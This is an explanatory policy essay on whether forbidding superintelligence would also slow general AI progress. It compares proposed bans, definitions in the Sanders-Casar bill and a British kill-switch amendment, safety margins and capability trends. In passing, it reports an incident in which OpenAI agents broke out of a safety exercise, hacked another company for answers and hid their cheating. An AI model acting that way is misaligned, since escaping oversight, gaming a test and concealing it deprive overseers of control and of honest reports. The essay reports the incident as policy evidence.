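# Forbidding superintelligence and limiting AI capabilities: whether one requires the other

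## The question, the terms and the four possible policies

Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It is still hypothetical, but several AI companies say they aim to build it, and since 2025 a growing number of people have asked governments to forbid it. An open letter of October 2025 called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on how to build it safely and the public consents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the letter. In September 2026 a British member of parliament introduced a bill against superintelligence and two members of the US Congress announced another, as Andrea Miotti recounts in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

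In the same month, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked developers to improve their models more slowly, but he did not ask anyone to forbid superintelligence. The heads of several rival companies backed his request.

Anyone drafting or judging a commitment to avoid superintelligence must ask whether it would slow the progress of AI capabilities, and whether slowing that progress requires it. Answering yes to either question leaves the other open, but people often treat them as one. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) uses "slowing down dangerous AI" to cover three things: a general slowdown, such as a fall in funding would cause; a shift of effort from riskier work to other work; and a halt to certain categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Grace grouped them because demanding safety before a specific development "implies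 slower progress". People who want to ban only superintelligence dispute that implication.

Slowing AI does not logically require a ban on superintelligence, since a collapse in funding would slow it without one. The harder question is whether a slowdown without a ban would achieve what its supporters want. Miotti argues that it would do nothing about the risk of human extinction, because superintelligence would still arrive.

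### What the words mean

*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, as distinct from how safely or how widely people use it. A model that can break into a bank's network has that capability when its training ends, even if its developer never releases it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, responding to Amodei, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding a model back slows its spread but does not reduce its capabilities.

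*Human-level general AI*, usually called AGI, roughly matches people across most cognitive work. It could, for example, keep a firm's accounts and draft its contracts about as well as the staff do. A superintelligence would be as far ahead of humans in nearly all cognitive work as chess programs already are in chess. Legal texts do not always separate the two levels. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes a definition that includes AGI because it covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

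The word "superintelligence" has also had a second meaning in the United States since September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports, so it includes ordinary chatbots. Some agencies still use the old term, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the resulting confusion. An American clause that forbids "superintelligence" without defining it could now be read as forbidding all AI.

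The remaining terms describe what a rule does:

- A *ban* is a rule against building a specified kind of system, permanently or until stated conditions hold. Many countries forbid the cloning of humans while the rest of biology carries on.
- A *halt* is a stop to all advance in general AI capabilities, for a time or indefinitely. A court order that stops work on a half-finished tower is similar: tenants on the completed floors can stay, but the tower gets no taller.
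- *Pacing* means slowing the advance of capabilities on purpose, without stopping it or ruling out superintelligence, much as a school might spread a one-year course over several years. One online proposal, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, puts a number on it. Progress of the size seen in 2025 would take 5 to 10 years, which is a tenth to a fifth of the 2025 speed, and the slowdown would last until someone builds superintelligence.
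- A *precursor* is an input, ability or research aim that a rule restricts because it brings superintelligence closer. Pharmacies limit sales of some cold medicines for a comparable reason, since drug makers can turn them into methamphetamine. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists automated AI research and hacking as precursors.

### How a frontier model comes about

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at a given date, so the label passes to newer models as they overtake older ones. Rules about AI mostly apply to the inputs used to build such models.

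The model is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers called weights that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay Keep the Future Human describes how training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network scores better on some task. For a language model, the first and largest task is to predict the next piece of text.

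Training an AI model takes *compute*, or computing power, which is usually measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A home computer that performed a hundred trillion operations a second would need more than 1,200 years to do that many. Developers therefore use thousands of specialized chips at once, and governments can in principle count these chips and inspect the buildings that hold them.

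Data is the material the network learns from, such as text, computer code, images and worked solutions. A model learns from it roughly as a student learns from textbooks and exercises, and better data can make the model more capable without extra compute.

Algorithms are the methods used to train models. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, as an LED bulb gives the same light as a filament bulb with a fraction of the electricity. Scher and colleagues use the historical trend, in which the compute needed falls threefold every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 4 × 10²² in five years, some 240 times fewer. A single invention can save far more compute than an average month of progress. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about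 7.2-fold on its own. A fixed limit on compute therefore permits more capable models each year, unless something also holds back algorithmic progress.

After the main training run, developers use smaller sets of examples, human feedback and tasks with checkable answers to teach the model to follow instructions and carry out long jobs. This later training, or post-training, can add a good deal of ability with comparatively little compute, so a rule that covered only the main run would miss it. A model can also do better by computing for longer before it answers, and limits on training don't restrict this.

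People used to do nearly all the research behind these improvements. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

### Four policies and who holds them

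Governments can forbid superintelligence or not, and they can slow general AI or not. Each of the four resulting policies has prominent defenders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants both a ban and a halt. ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, wants the ban while other AI development continues. Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, want a slowdown and no ban. Trump's stated position in September 2026 was to do neither.

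| Policy | Superintelligence | Other general AI | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban plus halt | Forbidden until stated conditions hold | Stops advancing; existing systems stay in use | MIRI, in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
| Ban while other AI advances | Forbidden | Goes on, apart from precursors | ControlAI, as Miotti presents it |
| Slowdown without a ban | Permitted, but later | Advances more slowly | Amodei; the AI Futures Project |
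| Neither | Permitted | Advances as fast as developers can manage | President Trump, September 2026 |

The proposals don't fit these labels exactly. MIRI's halt applies to general capabilities, and its draft treaty explicitly allows narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Two MIRI researchers wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a page in its online supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, argues that a ban on advanced AI research need not even take away today's chatbots. MIRI would stop the next, more capable generation from being developed.

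ControlAI's policy is less permissive than its slogan. Miotti calls AI in general vital for defense, science and economic competitiveness, and wants those uses to continue. But the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would also monitor and restrict precursors to superintelligence. If automated AI research is a precursor and is also the main reason ordinary models are improving so fast, restricting it would slow their improvement too. How much it would do so is an open question, and ControlAI's position depends heavily on the answer.

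The slowdown plans contain some prohibitions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", yet asks for legal speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing that plan, describe its central deal as a ban on "runaway intelligence explosions". Both plans restrict a way of reaching superintelligence but do not forbid superintelligence itself.

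Trump argued against a slowdown by pointing to competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he dismissed the industry's worries as a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He did concede that the authorities "can put guardrails" on new technologies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. His earlier order, of June 2026, did not go as far as authorizing mandatory licensing of AI models, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses.

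Some people would rather secure the ability to stop than decide now whether to use it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes". In testimony on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI similarly asked a Canadian parliamentary committee for the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict the most powerful general systems if the political will appears. He added that this off-switch would not shut down all AI development. A government could develop these means under any of the four policies.

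### When a ban starts to bind

How much the two kinds of ban differ depends on when a ban begins to change what developers do. On a road that ends at a cliff, a rule against driving over the edge doesn't affect drivers for most of the journey. A speed limit slows them the whole way, but a slow car that keeps going still reaches the edge. If fog hides the edge, a careful road authority will put its barrier well short of it, and drivers lose the use of the road in between. That stretch corresponds to the *safety margin*, the distance between the system that a rule forbids and the lower capability level at which the rule stops development.

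A little arithmetic makes the dependence exact. Suppose that capability were a single quantity, which is a simplification, since real models are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Let *C* be the level of today's best models, *L* the forbidden level, *M* the safety margin and *g* the advance per year. The ban then begins to bind after

(*L* − *M* − *C*) / *g* years.

If the forbidden level is 10 units above today's models and capabilities rise by 2 units a year, a margin of 2 units gives developers four years before the ban stops them. With a margin of 10 units, the ban is a halt from its first day. Pacing changes only the growth rate, *g*. At 1 unit a year, developers with the 2-unit margin would have eight years instead of four.

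The margin also has to be larger when progress is faster. A regulator needs time to notice that a developer is close to the line and to intervene, and capabilities keep rising meanwhile. If this takes half a year, the margin must cover at least half a year's advance, plus any error in measuring capabilities. At 2 units a year, that advance is 1 unit; if recursive self-improvement raised the rate to 8, it would be 4. So a slowdown makes a ban easier to enforce with a thin margin, and a government may want pacing for the sake of the ban even if neither strictly requires the other.

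A ban on superintelligence does have some early costs. Inspectors have to start work before AI comes near the forbidden line, and a company that has raised money on the promise of superintelligence could lose investors on the day the law passes. These costs are different from a halt to technical progress.

MIRI and ControlAI choose very different values for the margin *M*. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a large one because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and because they want development to stop before AGI can automate AI research. In effect, they set the margin equal to the whole remaining gap. Even a margin of a few years could be that large. The AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligence would come in 2030 if governments did nothing. On that assumption, about four years of progress remained at the end of 2026, so anyone who thought a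 four-year margin prudent would have to favor stopping development at once.

Miotti, by contrast, describes superintelligence as "something else entirely" from the AI he wants to keep. This amounts to denying that all AI capabilities lie on a single scale. If the forbidden capabilities are separate from the rest, developers could make AI much better at medicine or engineering without bringing it any closer to superintelligence. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) goes further, suggesting that a well-designed pause on the dangerous kind of AI could speed up the rest of technology.

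## Define what is forbidden and compare it with today's systems

A court or an inspector can't act on Miotti's "something else entirely" until someone turns it into a legal definition. That definition sets the forbidden level, *L*, and can by itself turn a ban into a halt, whatever the sponsors call it. Some wordings from 2025 and 2026 would cover the best models already in use, while others would cover only a machine far more capable than any human. The sponsors of the main American bill changed their wording within three weeks.

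### The Statement on Superintelligence

Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, sets the highest threshold for what is forbidden. Its one-sentence demand is for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". The definition, which is the usual one and compares AI with "all humans", is in a separate note on context. It leaves a great deal of AI permitted. A system that outdid every living mathematician and programmer, but judged business partners worse than an experienced manager does, would arguably fall outside it.

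The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released the letter on October 22, 2025. Its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The letter later reached 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

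People that far apart could sign the same text partly because it doesn't specify a method. It doesn't mention an agency, inspections or a limit on computing power. It also doesn't name anyone who would certify that scientists agree, and "buy-in" could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a run of favorable polls. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that these details were missing and would be difficult to supply, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus motivates people to work them out. Later events partly support Alexander's view, since Scher and colleagues soon offered their draft treaty as one way to put the letter into practice. Ball's objection still applies to copying the letter's wording into a statute, because a developer facing prosecution needs to know what is forbidden.

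### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

The first published definition, in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a low bar. It counted as superintelligence any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A press release from the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead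 described systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The first definition would have banned an AI that matched people without surpassing them, whereas the press release's would have banned it only if it had one of those dangerous abilities.

That gap already mattered on September 3, the day of the announcement. OpenAI released a model called Astra that day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman was right, the summary's wording would have outlawed a product that customers could already use. The clause on easy modification would extend the ban to even less capable models, since post-training is comparatively cheap. In a statement from ITIF (2026), Daniel Castro, president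 of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, attacked the proposal as a ban on "advances in artificial intelligence". The September 3 wording comes close to that description, though the bill's title does not support it.

Sanders and Casar did not publish the full text until they introduced the bill on September 23, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The sponsors' release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or one able to destroy or disempower humanity. It changes "a broad range" to "most" and drops "match", so a system that merely equals people is not a superintelligence under this wording.

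The bill nevertheless restricts many systems that fall short of superintelligence, through a list of precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them. The ban would also cover use inside the developer's own company. The first characteristic is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking past restrictions. The list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,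 Sanders* (2026).

Reason argues that the leading models already have these traits, and cites a press release in which the sponsors say that today's AI "can automate research to build smarter AI". A press release is weak evidence of what a statute means, and a court could decide that "automate" requires AI to do the whole job. It is harder to argue that today's models don't meet the bill's alternative, "greatly accelerate". In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Deception of humans may be even easier to prove. Axios recounts that more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise in July 2026, hacked the company Hugging Face for answers to their assignment,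 and tried to hide their cheating.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both statements are compatible with Reason's reading, because most small and older models would remain legal while the most capable ones would not. The pause would similarly apply only to systems that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴, would have stayed below that threshold.

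The bill would halt or at least sharply slow work on frontier models, and its sponsors are open about this. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told the Associated Press, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The slowdown comes from the precursor list and the pause. The definition of superintelligence alone, as given in the September 23 release, might not stop anything yet. A lawmaker who wanted the ban without the slowdown could in principle keep the definition and delete the rest, but that would leave almost no safety margin.

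After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing, larger bill. Reason notes that the larger bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A skinny bill would therefore need its own definition. Both versions of the larger bill were still in committee in November.

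### The British "kill switch" amendment

An earlier British proposal defines superintelligence by the threats it could pose rather than by comparison with people. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a government minister order data centers to shut down in an emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight ...". More than ten members from several parties supported the amendment. Unlike the British superintelligence bill of September 2026, it would not forbid building any AI system.

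This defines superintelligence by its effects, so a hacking system that could do all three things would count even if it knew nothing of medicine or law. The definition excludes any system that stays under control, including one that is brilliant at everything.

Sobel's amendment joins the three parts of its definition with "and", so a system must meet all three to count as a superintelligence. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents escaped human oversight, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's office. The agents did not upend international stability, so they would not have met the definition. If the amendment had used "or", they would have qualified, even though they were far from what "superintelligence" usually means.

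### "Super Intelligence" as an official name for AI

Trump announced his change of vocabulary at the United Nations on September 22, 2026, a week before he signed the order. He complained that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake and promised that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar answered the next day that experts were warning of superintelligence that could kill countless people, "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, which reports both remarks, concludes that Trump did not know the term had a specific meaning. If so, Trump was using the word for AI in general, while Casar was using it for a hypothetical machine.

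The order does more than add a synonym. It includes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old name, according to Nordangård's *Donald Trump and World Economic Forum are externalizing the Superintelligence (SI)*, a hostile blog post that quotes the text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, has had a web page on AI since 2017. It revised the page the day after the order. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* and describes the agency's ordinary work on testing and guidelines.

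The new usage has spread beyond the government. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, uses "SI" for the systems that solve mathematical problems and that it argues should be curing disease. It then cites a September poll, in which a majority favored an immediate halt to superintelligence development, as proof that Americans distrust SI. But respondents who favored a halt may have pictured either a machine beyond human control or a chatbot, so they may not all have been answering the same question. Anyone who cites American polls from after September 2026 should therefore check whether the question described the technology or only named it. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the forbidden abilities in the statute instead of relying on the name.

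### Three systems under six wordings

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see when we apply each one to the same three systems: a leading model of December 2026, a hypothetical AI that equals the median professional in all desk work, and a hypothetical AI that surpasses all humans.

The abilities of the leading models are very uneven. In mathematics they are often ahead of the experts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Townhall reports that unreleased systems at OpenAI and Anthropic have resolved hundreds of open problems, including the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, which carried a million-dollar prize. In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested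 GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations of a kind that would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49, for less than $3 each on average.

The same generation of models does much worse at other desk work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Models are also weak at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models 92 times to choose the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

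| Wording | Leading model, December 2026 | Median professional in all desk work | Beyond all humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025: far better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | No | No | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar summary, September 3: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be made to | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar release, September 23: exceeds humans across most domains | Arguably, against an average adult; no, against specialists | Yes, against an average adult; no, against specialists | Yes |
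| Sanders-Casar precursor traits: any one of six | Very likely | Yes | Yes |
| "Kill switch" amendment: can compromise security, escape oversight and upend stability | Not on present evidence | Unclear; depends on access and number of copies | Very likely |
| White House usage: any AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six wordings very likely cover a machine more capable than all humans, so they differ only over less capable systems. Developers build and sell such systems now or expect to build them next.

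The answers in the third row are split because "human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average adult, of a trained professional in each field, or of the best person alive. An AI that drafted contracts, read scans and debugged programs as well as a middling lawyer, radiologist and programmer would outperform an average adult in most domains, but would not outperform the professionals in any of their fields. Comparing AI with an average adult could therefore make the narrower definition of September 23 nearly as strict as the one it replaced. The Statement avoids this ambiguity by specifying "all humans", and a legislature could do the same.

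An AI as capable as the median professional would also fall under the precursor rule, because AI research is desk work. An AI as good as the median AI researcher could run in thousands of copies, which together would meet any reasonable test of accelerating research, even if no single copy did anything a person could not.

The same wording also covers more systems as AI improves. When the Statement appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of the paid computer projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety published with Scale AI. A law against AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks would have looked like a precaution against something distant then. Eleven months later, on the day Sanders and Casar proposed such a law, the president of OpenAI thought his company might already have built AGI.

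### What a regulator can test, and when

Definitions based on ability have the practical advantage that an examiner can apply them before a model leaves the laboratory, without waiting for harm to occur. Developers save copies of a model during training, and an examiner can give each copy the same tasks and compare its scores with those of people. A regulator can also use the trend in these scores to estimate how far the next model is from the forbidden level of ability.

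The method becomes less reliable as models become more capable than the examiners. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's physics answers wrong, then found that the model was right and the human solutions contained the errors. Experts could settle those cases by checking the work, but with an AI far beyond all humans, they might be unable to tell a correct answer from a persuasive mistake. The Statement's definition therefore excludes ordinary AI, but it is hard to confirm whether a system near the threshold meets it. The "matches humans" definition is easier to test but covers much more.

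Definitions by effect are harder to apply in advance. The only conclusive proof that a system can disempower humanity is that it has done so, and by then regulators could no longer act. An examiner can test whether a model breaks out of a simulated network, but this measures a component ability, such as hacking or evading oversight, and someone must still infer the effect from it. In practice, a definition by effect becomes a list of abilities, much like the precursor list in the Sanders-Casar bill. A definition by effect suits the British amendment better than it would suit a ban, because a minister with emergency powers is responding to events already under way.

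Neither kind of definition can be tested on a system that does not exist yet. Before a training run starts, an inspector can examine only the chips, the data, the planned number of operations, the stated aim and the record of earlier models. A law against developing superintelligence, as opposed to releasing it, must rely on this evidence at least until there is a partly trained model to examine.

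### Whether superintelligence is too vague to ban

Critics can make a serious case that this definition is too vague for a criminal law. There is no agreed measure of general intelligence, nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the abilities that would make one possible may be the same ones that make an AI a good engineer. The Sanders-Casar bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years, which Reason points out would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts can strike down a criminal law that gives people no fair notice of what it forbids. The phrase "could lead to" is especially vulnerable to such a challenge, since almost any gain in general reasoning could eventually lead to superintelligence.

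Part of the objection goes too far, because a concept with blurred edges can still have clear cases. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs separate bald from not bald. Similarly, an AI that outperformed every human at nearly everything would clearly be superintelligent. The vagueness causes problems at lower levels of capability, where a ban with a safety margin has to apply.

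Lawmakers have long handled this problem by banning a proxy that is easier to measure. Drunk-driving laws are meant to keep impaired people off the road, but impairment is hard to measure at the roadside, so most countries forbid driving above a fixed blood alcohol level. Some drivers above the limit would have got home safely, and some below it are dangerous. Legislatures accept those errors because drivers can know the rule beforehand and a police officer can check it in a minute.

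Several American AI bills already work this way. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would send "advanced" systems to the Department of Energy for testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill identifies these systems by how they were trained. Six months before his superintelligence bill, Sanders used a cruder proxy, data center construction, which an inspector can check without a theory of intelligence. His earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop construction until Congress had passed a law to protect the public from AI.

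The proxies answer the objection that a ban would be too vague, but each restricts more than superintelligence and also misses some routes to it. A freeze on data centers would limit the computing power available to hospitals and schools, and would not stop better algorithms from running on existing chips. A threshold in training operations would cover a harmless model that took many operations to train and miss a dangerous one that took few. Supporters of a ban who rely on these proxies can no longer fully claim that ordinary AI would be unaffected. How much of that claim they must give up depends on whether the abilities people want from AI can improve without the ones the proxy is meant to prevent.

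## Judge whether ordinary progress leads to superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence needs proxies and wide safety margins only if ordinary progress in AI leads there. If models could improve every year at medicine, accounting and programming without coming near the forbidden level, the ban would disturb almost nobody. The argument that ordinary progress does lead to superintelligence has five premises:

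1. There is no ceiling near human level.
2. Gains are general, so work on one ability raises others.
3. Growth continues at something like its present rate.
4. No clear signal marks the last safe step.
5. Commercial and military incentives keep each next step attractive.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that steady improvement eventually produces superintelligence. Premise 4 is that developers may not notice in time, and premise 5 is that they won't stop voluntarily.

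The main rival view is that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and will transform the world slowly and under human control. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Scott Alexander replied that July in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

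### Premise 1: no ceiling near human level

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they doubt that AI will far surpass people in most of the work that matters. They argue that computers win at chess because human brains are too slow for it. In many other tasks, part of the outcome is random, and skilled people may already do about as well as possible. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, who are allowed to work in teams and use simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

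Alexander agrees that randomness limits how accurate forecasts can be, but sees no reason for that limit to be at the level of today's best humans. The best forecasting has improved before. Philip Tetlock, who began studying forecasting around 1985, found a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of combining many people's forecasts that beat individuals.

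By the summer of 2026, people and AI were close to evenly matched at forecasting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that the best AI forecasters would score about 31 on a Metaculus scale on which top professionals score 36. AI was gaining 0.9 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in about six months. In a recent Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot came third.

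*AI forecasting in 2026* is more skeptical. Professional forecasters beat the bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and they still lead individual bots on the site's leaderboard. Papers that report parity usually test AI on questions whose outcomes are already known, so the AI may have had access to the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, though it may not for much longer. Alexander, who found no decisive refutation of it, expects a clear answer by about mid-2028.

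In mathematics, AI has already surpassed what the best people had achieved. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved since 1859. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, suggests that the proof may be the most important advance in the field in a century. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case. Unlike a plan for a merger, a proof can be checked by a computer, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works.

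Even if AI's judgment leveled off near that of the best humans, AI would still be faster and cheaper. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. A human superforecaster put the chance at 5 to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Such an AI might never meet the definition in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires it to be far better than all humans at nearly everything, but thousands of copies of it could still be very powerful.

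### Premise 2: gains are general

AI forecasters are usually ordinary frontier models inside a program that guides their research. Metaculus found that such a program improves forecasting about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. A developer who waits nine months for a better general model, without working on forecasting, would therefore get about the same improvement. This is fairly direct evidence that general progress raises a particular ability.

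Even the skeptics expect single models to do well across many fields. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three members of the AI Futures Project, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups thought that one AI system might match or beat experts on all the standard tests by 2027 or 2028, without special tuning for each test.

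The strongest evidence against premise 2, however, is that high test scores do not guarantee competence at work. Das's *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* reports that Yoshua Bengio said in February 2026 that AGI was becoming a meaningless goal, because AI would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways" and also dangerous in the wrong hands. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* similarly objects that the word "superintelligence" treats distinct capacities, such as recall and sound judgment, as one property that developers can simply increase.

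Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the unevenness to differences in how AI can learn each task. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours, but a self-driving car has to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed, and the process took more than two decades. They add that much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn each trade, or even each workplace, separately. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He thinks AI learns to drive slowly only because it needs too much data, and that developers can reduce that need.

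The evidence supports premise 2 for work that people do at a computer and can check afterwards. It is weaker for work that depends on other people or on long experience of one place. For a ban, though, what matters is whether dangerous abilities improve along with useful ones, not whether all abilities improve together. Hacking is computer work with results that are easy to check, so the stronger evidence applies to it.

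### Premise 3: growth continues

The most widely used measure of growth comes from METR. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, give the same tasks to AI models, and estimate each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of five models. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) adds a sixth, Claude Mythos Preview.

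| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | about 16 hours |

Growth has also sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023. Williams reports that by November 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold each year at the long-run rate and 8- to 16-fold at the recent one. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings beyond Mythos Preview's. Models would reach it in early 2030 at the long-run rate and during 2028 at the recent one.

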